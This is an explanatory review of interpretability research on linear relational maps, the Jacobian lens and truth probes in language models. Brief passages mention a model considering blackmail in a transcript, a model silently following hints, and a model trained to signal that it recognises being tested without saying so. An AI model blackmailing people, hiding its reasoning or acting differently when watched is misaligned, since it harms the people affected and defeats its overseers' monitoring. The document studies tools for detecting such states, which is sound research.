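To check whether the model uses the information in the map, Hernandez and colleagues also ran a causal test. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change this to "guitar", they took the output activation o′ for the guitarist Cat Stevens, subtracted the output o for Miles Davis, and used an approximate inverse of W to find the change in s that should produce the difference:

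Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the top answer. The success rate, called causality, averaged 81% across relations, compared with 59% for faithfulness.

Part of this gap comes from the size of the edit. The map's formula divides Δs by β, but the researchers found that edits worked better without the division, so their edits were 2.25 times as long as the formula implies. The edits' success is good evidence that W identifies directions the model uses, but weaker evidence that it predicts how far to move along them.

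The original study covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for just under half of the relations. GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in OLMo-3-7B, a newer open model, where faithfulness was 87.5% for country capitals and 7.5% for a person's father.

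| Relation | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, causality | OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 99% | 87.5% |
| Athlete to sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| Country to currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Star to constellation | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Landmark to country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Person to father | 7% | 28% | 7.5% |
| Company to chief executive | 6% | 31% | 5% |

### How a high score can mislead

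Some of these scores are higher than a map would get on new subjects. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of β for each relation, then chose the best of the 36 combinations using the same subjects on which they report scores. They also scored every subject in the dataset, including the eight in the prompt and the eight used to compute the map. For capitals, only eight of the 24 countries were in neither group.

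A harder test used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B gave all 22 capitals correctly, but the map produced only 12. The map was right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset and five of the 13 the researchers added, which are mentioned less often in text. When it failed, it sometimes repeated the country's name or gave a famous city linked to the country, such as Paris for Morocco.

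A map can also score well by giving every subject the same answer. With β = 0, the map ignores the subject, yet it still matched GPT-J 17% of the time in the average relation. In the relation between landmarks and continents, 74% of the answers are "Antarctica". Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) left that relation out of *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* for this reason. They also preferred causality to faithfulness, because a model early in training often repeats one token, which a map can easily match.

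The usual practice of comparing only the first token of each answer makes this problem worse. Asked where people studied, OLMo-3-7B began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always answered "University" would therefore have a faithfulness of 59%, the same as the fitted map. For presidents' birth and election years, Rohweder and colleagues at first measured 100%, because the model and the map both produced a space before the number. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%.

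Default answers don't explain the whole effect, though. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted maps by regression on three quarters of the subjects in each of 28 relations and tested them on the rest. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the maps matched the model's first token 53–56% of the time. Always giving the relation's most common answer would have matched it about 20% of the time.

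### What W and b contribute

In many transformers, the activation at a subject's name doesn't depend on the text that follows it, because tokens can't attend to later tokens. "LeBron James" has the same activation before "plays the sport of" as before "was born in". The linear map must therefore select the sport or the birthplace.

Rohweder and colleagues tested which part does this by swapping parts between two maps. They kept b (which in their version includes β) from the map for capitals and replaced its W with the one for largest cities. The hybrid produced 12 of the 22 capitals, as many as the original map. The opposite swap produced eight largest cities, compared with 12 for the original largest-city map. Using b alone produced no correct answers for either relation. W thus seems to bring out cities associated with the country, while b favours capitals or largest cities in general.

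The reading direction that separates two answers comes from W, so two relations with nearly the same W also have nearly the same reading directions. A researcher who found such a direction using questions about capitals might call it a "capital" direction, although it would carry much the same information about largest cities.

Christ and colleagues applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and also concluded that the maps extract broad properties such as gender or country. Maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and character traits were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. This result is weak evidence on its own, because guessing between two genders would give about 50% accuracy, but the same pattern appeared for countries and antonyms.

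The constant b matters less for relations between word forms, such as a noun and its plural, than for other relations. Xia and Kalita found that adding b to W raised faithfulness from 90% to 95% on word-form relations and from 40% to 61% on the others.

### Why capitals work and fathers don't

Merullo and colleagues explain the differences between relations by how often the model saw the facts. They counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same stretch of training text for two OLMo models, and used document counts for GPT-J. In OLMo-7B, the average count for a relation correlated with causality at 0.82. Causality was consistently above 90% once the average count passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held even early in training for the OLMo models, whose earlier versions they could test.

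Models are also more accurate on frequent facts, but this does not seem to fully explain the link between frequency and linear maps. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time for these pairs, which had appeared together just 21 times on average in training. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that the link is causal, because showing this would require training models on altered data.

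Rohweder and colleagues propose that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation, before the model has read any question. They measure this with what they call an entity lens, adapted from the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over general text. For a country, they take eight other countries, put each into the prompt "{} is known for", and compute the Jacobian J_i. The lens output for a subject s is then the average of

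J_i(s − s_i),

which the unembedding turns into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For each relation, they look up where the model's own answer stands in this ranking and take the median over subjects. The lens uses no question, no answers and the same layer for every relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

The lens resembles part of the map, which makes this less surprising. Both multiply the subject's activation by an averaged Jacobian, and the exchange of parts showed that a Jacobian from one question can often replace another's. Both would also be less accurate if the model misidentified the subject from its name. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens ranked "machining" and "CNC" highly, apparently because the model processed the name as a reference to computer-controlled machine tools.

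Text generated by the model provides more independent evidence. For 14 relations, the researchers had the model generate open-ended text about each subject and counted how often the answer appeared. Based on their published figures, the rank correlation between this count and faithfulness is about 0.7, with clear exceptions. The largest city appeared for only 21% of countries, but its map had a faithfulness of 92%, while constellations appeared for 48% of stars and their map had a faithfulness of 47%.

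The result also varies between models. In the six others that Rohweder and colleagues tested, the lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. For Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.34 with the original prompt. After seeing this low figure, they added a line break at the start of the prompt, and the correlation rose to 0.66. The logit lens had a higher correlation in that model, at 0.79.

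A third explanation is the number of possible answers, since choosing among a handful of sports is easier than choosing among hundreds of fathers' names. In OLMo-3-7B, however, the average number of subjects per answer had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with faithfulness, and controlling for it raised the lens's correlation slightly, to 0.76. The number of answers matters mostly at the extremes. Maps for a name's gender did better than the lens predicted, because there are only two answers, and maps for fathers, mothers and chief executives did worse.

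On the same model, co-occurrence in training text had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness, compared with 0.74 for the lens. Merullo and colleagues measured causality and counted co-occurrences differently, so this result doesn't refute theirs. Prominence in the subject's activation currently predicts faithfulness better than frequency does, but the two explanations are compatible, because a fact that a model has seen thousands of times is likely to become prominent.

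### Phrasing, layer and model

Hernandez and colleagues tried four ways of asking GPT-J for a capital, and faithfulness varied little, from 84% to 87%. But they computed a new map for each wording, so this doesn't show that one map works for all four. In a separate test that kept the map fixed, they applied maps computed from prompts with worked examples to activations from prompts containing only the subject's name, and the results were similar.

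In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied questions about whole sentences, such as which language a sentence is in or whether it is true. They trained linear probes to predict, from a sentence's activation, the probability the model gives each possible answer when given the question. For the truth question, they trained a separate probe for each wording of the answer options: "True" and "False", "Valid" and "Invalid", and "Yes" and "No". The probes for Llama-3.1-8B did about equally well across the wordings. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, performance varied substantially, most of all in early layers.

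When the question was which language a sentence was in, the probe's agreement with the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma. On subjectivity, Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence. A probe can match such answers without using any information about the sentence, so Valer and colleagues propose checking how much a model's answers vary before interpreting a good fit.

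Their probes also found linear structure where averaged Jacobians didn't. The Jacobian method performed nearly as well as the probes only for truth, and on some other questions it mostly gave the same one or two answers. A low faithfulness score for an averaged Jacobian therefore doesn't prove that no linear map exists. But the probes had an advantage, because they learned from thousands of sentences and the Jacobian method used only a few.

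The best layer depends on the property. In Llama, language and tense were linearly readable in early layers, while truth and subjectivity were most readable in middle layers. In GPT-J, the map from athletes to sports worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers replace facts about the subject with information about the next word. When they shortened the prompts so that the sport was the next word after the athlete's name (e.g. "Lionel Messi"), faithfulness no longer dropped in later layers.

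### Linear relations and invented answers

A linear map produces an output for any activation, including that of a subject absent from the model's training data. Lu and colleagues suspected that models are therefore more likely to hallucinate an answer when the relation is linear. They made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four models questions such as which constellation the star "Bolo-03459" belongs to. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination. They measured each relation's linearity on real subjects, by how much closer a fitted linear map brought the subject's activation to the object's. Models hallucinated more often on more linear relations, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models.

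The number of possible answers could again explain the link between linearity and hallucination, because "Scorpius" is easier to guess than the name of an unknown company's chief executive. Linearity still predicted hallucination after Lu and colleagues controlled for several measures of how varied the answers were, but not significantly after they controlled for the effective number of answers. In most models, adding an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure removed nearly all the invented answers. Lu and colleagues didn't apply their maps to the made-up subjects, so their results don't show whether the maps predict the specific answers the models invented.

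## The Jacobian lens

The maps for capitals and sports average Jacobians over a few prompts that ask the same question. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) averages them over general text instead. This gives one matrix for each layer of a model, and each matrix gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. It uses the same directions on every prompt, so it can work only to the extent that directions keep their effects from one text to another.

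### From an activation to a list of words

Let h_ℓ,t be the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let y_t′ be the activation at the end of the network at position t′. The lens matrix for layer ℓ is

J_ℓ = average of ∂y_t′/∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, with U as the unembedding:

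lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J_ℓ h)).

This gives every token a score, and the researchers look at the highest-ranked tokens. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", these include "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Each row of UJ_ℓ is the lens vector of one token. Up to the final normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation, so the vector works as a probe. The researchers also use it to steer the model.

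They use 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. They run the model on each sequence and store the activations. They then take one entry of the final activation, sum it over all positions, and use a backward pass to differentiate the sum with respect to every earlier activation. A token can't influence earlier positions, so the derivative at position t contains only effects on t and later positions. Averaging these derivatives over t gives one row of the sequence's matrix. They repeat this for every entry, then average the matrices over sequences. In Sonnet 4.5, they stop one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

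The formula averages over target positions t′, but the published pseudocode sums over them, so earlier source positions t count more. In a 128-token sequence, the derivative at the first token adds up effects on 128 positions, while the derivative at the last token includes only its effect on its own position. Each pair of source and target positions gets equal weight, which gives source positions in the first half of the sequence 75% of the total. If the code averaged over each token's targets before averaging over tokens, all source positions would count equally, and tokens' effects on their own positions would get 4.2% of the weight instead of 1.6%. The imbalance is smaller if tokens mainly affect their own position and the next few.

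For sequences of equal length, the sum otherwise gives the same result as the average over all pairs, because the two differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for 128 tokens) that the final normalisation removes. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a published set of lenses for an open model, notes that Anthropic's reference code also drops the first four source positions and the last one. In a 128-token sequence, the earliest remaining source then has 124 targets and the latest has two. Ostrow and colleagues define the lens with a fixed number of later positions, which weights all sources equally but leaves out a token's effect on its own position.

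### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. It assumes that a direction has the same meaning in a middle layer as in the final layer. This is reasonable in late layers, because residual connections carry most of the activation forward unchanged, but it becomes less accurate in earlier layers. The tuned lens fits a matrix and a constant for each layer, trained so that its readout matches the model's next-token probabilities.

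Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept, such as a planned rhyme or a partial result in arithmetic. The researchers knew the concept in advance, and it appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted how often it was among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It was modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions and word associations, and much better on the other four sets. The tuned lens did worst, and its top tokens almost never included the concept in the poetry and association sets.

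The tuned lens tends to show the answer too early. On a question with "Mars" as its intermediate step and "red" as its answer, it showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda attributes this to the tuned lens's use of regression, which picks up whatever correlates with an activation, including concepts that later layers have yet to compute. A Jacobian instead measures the effect of a very small change in the activation.

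This explanation is incomplete, because in one idealised case the two methods agree exactly. If the activations x follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and the output F depends only on x, a result called Stein's lemma gives

average of ∂F/∂x = Cov(F, x) Σ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the matrix that least-squares regression would find. Real models meet neither condition. Ostrow and colleagues object to using the lemma to explain the lens because activations are far from normal, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The output also depends on activations at other positions, which are correlated with x. If two tokens both carry the topic of a text, a regression on one token's activation also picks up the other's effect. The Jacobian holds the other token's activation at the source layer fixed.

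### What the average keeps and loses

Let u be a token's unembedding vector and K the Jacobian in one context. Ignoring the final normalisation, the gradient of the token's score with respect to the activation is Kᵀu, and its average over contexts is J_ℓᵀu, the lens vector. A small step along a unit vector v raises the score at an average rate of v · J_ℓᵀu, which is highest when v points along the lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) therefore describes the lens vector as the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts. This holds for small steps, averaged over text like the corpus. A step along the lens vector can still lower the score in some of those contexts.

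Effects with opposite signs cancel in the average. Ostrow and colleagues make this precise by factoring the length of J_ℓv, for a unit vector v, into three numbers:

|J_ℓ v| = size × lag coherence × context coherence.

Size is the average length of the change that v causes at a later position. Lag coherence is 1 if the change is the same at all later positions and lower if it varies. Context coherence, as before, measures agreement between texts. When opposite effects in different texts cancel, context coherence is zero and the lens gives the same result as for a direction with no effect. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

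Changes that alternate from word to word cancel too, so the lens favours slowly changing information, such as a document's topic, over grammatical details. Ostrow and colleagues propose recovering fast-changing information with a family of lenses, each of which weights later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, each lens favoured the hidden variable that changed at the matching rate.

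Ostrow and colleagues tested cancellation between contexts in a similar setting. The training sequences showed the values of three hidden two-valued variables, and a signal in the preceding token indicated whether the value shown was correct or flipped. One variable was never flipped, another was flipped 12.5% of the time and the third half the time. An ideal predictor would have context coherences of 1, 0.75 and 0. In the trained transformer, the lens ranked the variables in the same order, but the coherence of the third was much higher than zero. They take this as a hint that transformers tend to process information the same way in every context. One toy model is weak evidence for this, but such a tendency would help explain why shared directions are so common.

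In addition to the loss from cancellation, the Jacobian lens lacks a constant term like the b in the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues. J_ℓh is therefore not a first-order approximation of the final activation, even though Gurnee and colleagues describe the lens as replacing all later layers with J_ℓ.

Dropping the constant may help in finding intermediate concepts, because the constant contains what the model would predict regardless of the activation, such as common words. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in early layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens at predicting the next token came from its constant. When they removed the constant, the two lenses gave nearly the same readouts.

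The lens also applies a derivative to the whole activation, although a derivative describes small changes. Suppose later layers respond to a feature of strength x with the S-shaped curve tanh(x), and x is near zero in most of the corpus, so the average slope is close to 1. For a text with x = 5, the lens gives a reading of about 5, but the actual response can't exceed 1, so the lens can rank a strong feature too high. Any component shared by all activations also shifts a given word's score by the same amount in every text, so comparing one word's score between texts is safer than comparing different words' scores within a text.

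### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts. Given lens vectors v_s and v_t for a source and a target word, they find the coefficients c_s and c_t with which the two vectors best reconstruct the activation, and exchange them. This is equivalent to adding

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s).

The swap moves every activation along the same line, by a distance that depends on how much more of the source than of the target the activation contains. It directly tests whether one direction works across prompts when the strength is adjusted to each activation.

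In the simplest test, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. The new item entered the top five in 88% of trials. The lens vector for "rugby" is by definition the direction that most raises the score of "rugby" on average, so some success was to be expected.

They then tested whether other ways of finding a concept's direction give the same result. For each concept, they took the model's activations on prompts like "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average over other concepts. They split the resulting vector into two parts. One was built from at most 16 lens vectors and held 6–7% of the variance, and the other was the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swap with each. A similar test used questions with an unstated intermediate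 step, such as identifying the animal that spins webs, and counted a swap as successful if the answer that fits the new intermediate ranked first.

| Vectors used for the swap | Naming an item (target in top 5) | Two-step question (target ranked first) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest, with the lens coefficients held fixed | 0% | 6% |

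For the last row, the researchers kept the concept's lens coefficients at their original values in all later layers and positions. This removed most of the remaining effect, so the rest of the vector seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the concept along its lens directions.

The two-step results are the stronger evidence. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6, although the lens vectors for these words weren't built to promote either number. The "ant" vector might still contain some of the direction for "6". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers' vectors, and found that swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda finds this convincing, but when his team repeated the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, they found that on some prompts swapping the answer was about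 as effective as swapping the intermediate word.

A further experiment tested the same swap on different questions, for example by exchanging "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the correct answer for the new concept came first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the size of the swap raised this to 101. A single pair of vectors can therefore redirect several computations, but the swap failed in about half of the trials even at double strength.

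Most failures occurred where the source word's lens vector was only weakly present in the activation, especially among numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent small numbers along other directions. A simpler cause may also contribute. In the swap formula, if c_s is small, then c_s − c_t is also small, so the swap hardly moves the activation. That would also explain why doubling the swap helped. Moving every activation by the same distance could separate the two explanations.

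### The same vector in different tasks

Whether a lens vector affects the output can depend on the task. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. The swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks, so the readout alone would not have predicted the difference. The pattern held across eight passages.

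Line lengths gave a similar result. When the model reported the number of characters in a line, swapping lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't affect where the model broke lines when it continued the text, although it needs the length for that too. Here, number words hardly appeared in the lens unless the question required them, so the model evidently represents the length in some other way that the lens misses.

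The effect of a lens vector also depends on the position of the output. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", at every token of the user's message. In most trials, the model named the added concept at the point in its reply where it reported what it had detected. The vector didn't make it output "lightning" at earlier tokens of the reply. The lens vector is an average over all later positions, but here nearly all of its effect was at one of them.

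Removing lens vectors also affected some tasks much more than others. At each position, the researchers zeroed the activation's components along the ten most active lens vectors, excluding vectors for words the model was about to say. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and grammatical judgements barely changed. Performance on mathematical word problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning.

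These results support the claim that lens vectors predict outputs on average, but not that they do so in every case. Moving along a lens vector affects many computations that use a concept flexibly, but does nothing in some ordinary tasks. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between deliberate and automatic processing. They compare the lens directions to the global workspace, which, according to one theory of the brain, makes information available for report and reasoning. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on lens vectors, so researchers have to test each new task.

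### How much Jacobians vary between texts

The amount of text needed to estimate a useful average Jacobian gives some indication of how much the individual Jacobians agree, although they don't have to agree closely for the average to be useful. If they had little in common, an average over ten sequences would be mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens computed from only ten sequences recovered intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses, and that more data brought modest gains. Nanda reads their results as showing that even one sequence works fairly well.

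*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compared lenses from two separate samples of 25 documents by multiplying fixed random vectors by each transposed lens matrix. The results had a cosine similarity of 0.987, which allows a rough estimate of how much lenses from single documents differ. If each document gives a common vector plus independent noise, averaging 25 documents divides the squared length of the noise by 25, so one document's noise has about a third of the squared length of the common vector. Lenses from two single documents would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The Jacobians for individual pairs of positions must vary more than this, because each document's matrix is already an average over many positions.

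The residual connection can account for part of this agreement, as in other comparisons of Jacobians. The same page reports that directions from a randomly initialised network had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with those from the trained one. Subtracting the vector that passes through unchanged reduced the similarity to 0.008. Studies that compare lenses without this correction will overstate how much of the layers' computation is shared.

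Ostrow and colleagues found that an average Jacobian can look unlike the individual ones. They computed 768 Jacobians for each of four models, at eight positions in each of 96 texts. Each Jacobian described the effect of one token on the next, from the middle of the network to the end. For example, if one matrix keeps the first coordinate and deletes the second, and another does the reverse, their average halves both coordinates and loses the selectivity that each matrix had.

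Their test on held-out text is more encouraging. They fitted lenses to Wikipedia articles, took the 50 directions that each lens amplified most, and measured how coherent their effects were on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In all four models, these directions had more consistent effects than random ones, and consistency declined from the most amplified directions to the least. The directions that averaging finds on one kind of text are therefore at least partly shared with other kinds. The test used the average Jacobian's strongest directions, whereas a word's lens vector is a mixture of many directions, so an individual word may transfer better or worse than these results suggest.

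Gurnee and colleagues report that the Jacobians of individual positions and prompts are sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are far larger than the rest. In a mean over prompts, a prompt whose Jacobian is fifty times the usual size counts as much as fifty ordinary prompts. The researchers considered leaving out outliers, and tried replacing the mean with the median. This made little difference to how well the lens recovered concepts, so a few extreme prompts don't seem to be responsible for the results.

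The researchers also tried counting only a token's effect on its own position, or only its effects on later positions, and the qualitative results did not change. But Nanda points out that in the same experiments, the versions restricted to a token's own position were only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the Jacobian lens's advantage came from including later positions. In another variant, the researchers held the attention weights fixed while differentiating. The lens worked about as well, and removing its vectors sometimes had a larger effect on the output, so most of the useful average effect seems not to depend on changes in where the model attends.

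### Early layers and missing concepts

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens gives mostly meaningless words. The model may not have computed the concepts yet, or early layers may represent them in a form that the average Jacobian can't capture, since more nonlinear layers lie between those layers and the output. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open.

One of their experiments, which didn't use the lens, suggests that something does change at that depth. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, it stayed close to one country's activation and then jumped to the other's at a threshold. This pattern resembles the flat regions around each weekday in Llama-3.1-8B,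 and it is another reason to expect that a derivative will be a poor predictor of the effect of fully replacing one concept with another.

Even where the lens works well, its vectors account for little of the activation. Combinations of about 25 lens vectors, the typical number active at once, explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained. This isn't evidence against the directions the lens finds, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's effect on the output places no limit on how much or how little variance it explains. But because the vectors account for so little of the activation, their success is weak evidence about the rest of it, which seems to hold most of the model's grammatical and bookkeeping information.

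The lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so in a transcript where the model was considering blackmail, it showed just the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a variant called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, subtracted the overall average and multiplied the result by an inverse covariance matrix. By Stein's lemma, this would approximate an averaged gradient if activations were normally distributed. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for finding and swapping intermediate concepts, however many tokens the concepts took. The original lens did much worse on concepts that took more tokens. But the template lens relies on correlations, as the tuned lens does, so it sometimes showed the answer too early.

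### Replications and a failure on GPT-2

Several people have rebuilt the lens on open models. Nanda's team used 25 sequences for Qwen 3.6 27B, reproduced several of the original experiments, and got reasonable results with only four sequences on a 397-billion-parameter model. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tried the spider question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. *JLence* rebuilt the method from its description for four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and found that its Jacobians matched the effects of small real changes to within about 2%. This check shows that the code computes derivatives correctly, but it doesn't show that their average is useful.

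A replication on GPT-2 had a very different outcome. Its author ranked the vocabulary with each lens on 60 held-out prompts and recorded the rank of the model's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the Jacobian lens did better in one of 23 layers, by a single place in median rank. Raising the number of sequences from 30 to 150 didn't help in GPT-2 Small, and neither did correcting for how common each token is.

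This part of the result is consistent with the original paper. In Gurnee and colleagues' own next-token test, the Jacobian lens came last, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They count this in its favour, because a lens that shows "spider" in the middle of a computation will be poor at predicting "8". That argument is convenient for them, but their swap experiments support it, since the Jacobian lens's vectors had the largest effects on the answer.

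The GPT-2 replication also tested predictions of tokens one to five positions further on, a more relevant test because the Jacobian lens averages over later positions. The Jacobian lens again did worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 Small, it typically gave the actual later tokens 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap was smaller but grew with distance, although the method's rationale suggests it should shrink.

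Some features of the experiment may have put the lens at a disadvantage. Leaving out the first 32 source positions improved its average rank in GPT-2 Small's early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, so extreme Jacobians at the start of each text evidently distorted the average. The logit lens still did better in every layer. The test also scored the lens on predicting the exact words that followed, and a lens could identify what a text is about without predicting those words. The replication didn't include tests that look for known intermediate concepts or swap them. It is still reasonable evidence that the lens's advantage doesn't extend to small, old models, on which the logit lens is known to work unusually well. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

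Reading one chosen concept across many prompts is a harder test for a lens than finding a suggestive word on a few. A commenter on Nanda's review used a published lens for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect when a model was silently following hints. The lens scored 0.746 on held-out data, compared with 0.690 for a word-count method, a gap smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance.

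Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled setting in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They scored its earlier activations by how much probability the Jacobian lens gave to words about evaluation and deployment, but none of the 22 variants of this score reliably predicted whether the sign would appear. They had computed the lens on the model before this training, which may have changed the relevant directions. Ten linear probes also failed, so the problem may be that no single direction for recognising a test works across these prompts, or that the sign is an imperfect label for that recognition.

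## Probes tested on new tasks and datasets

To test whether a reading direction keeps its meaning across datasets, researchers fit a linear probe on one dataset and score it on others without refitting. If the direction keeps its meaning, the probe should do about as well on the new data as a probe fitted to that data. Many of these tests concern truth, because true and false statements are easy to collect and a reliable truth probe would help people check a model's answers.

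### Reading a transfer matrix

With several datasets, the scores form a transfer matrix, with a column for each training dataset and a row for each test dataset. The diagonal holds each probe's score on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. The usual score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen true example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, guessing scores 0.5 and a completely reversed ranking scores 0.

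AUROC depends only on the order of a probe's readings, so it tests the probe's direction but not its threshold. If every reading is higher on the new dataset, the probe can rank all the examples correctly and still classify all of them as true.

Suppose a probe fitted on history questions scores 0.95 on new history questions and 0.60 on arithmetic. To interpret the 0.60, we need the score of a probe fitted on arithmetic. If that score is 0.62, the activations contain little linear information about whether arithmetic answers are right, and no direction would have done much better. If it is 0.90, the activations contain the information but the history direction doesn't capture it. If the history probe had instead scored 0.10 on arithmetic, its direction would carry the information with the sign reversed, but we would need labelled arithmetic examples to know to flip it.

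### Early evidence for a truth direction

In 2022, Burns and co-workers looked for a truth direction without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to get opposite readings. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements were linearly separable in several models, and that a direction fitted on one topic could work on others. Later papers often cite their work as evidence that truth directions generalise, but Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, list it among the negative results because Marks and Tegmark's probes did worse on new datasets. They also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that adding negations to statements reduced the accuracy of an earlier kind of truth probe by about 20%.

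Whether probes transfer to negated statements seems to depend on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes fitted on single statements also transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and to question answering. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low threshold.

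### Truth probes across seven tasks

Azizian and colleagues used a more varied set of tasks. They had Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct answer questions from seven datasets and fitted probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred fairly well between three datasets of factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They transferred much worse between most other pairs of datasets, including between factual questions and biology or arithmetic. Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

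These probes had a different target from Marks and Tegmark's, which were trained on statements written by people. If a model gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, its activations may contain no sign that the answer is false. The probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which could well differ between recalling a name and doing a sum. Poor transfer on this task is therefore only weak evidence against a common direction for statements that the model can recognise as true or false.

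More varied training data did not solve the problem. A probe fitted on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh itself. A weighted sum of the six separate probes also did worse, even when the researchers chose the weights using labels from the seventh dataset. Thresholds transferred badly too. On a new task, probes fitted on the other six accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the threshold cut the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

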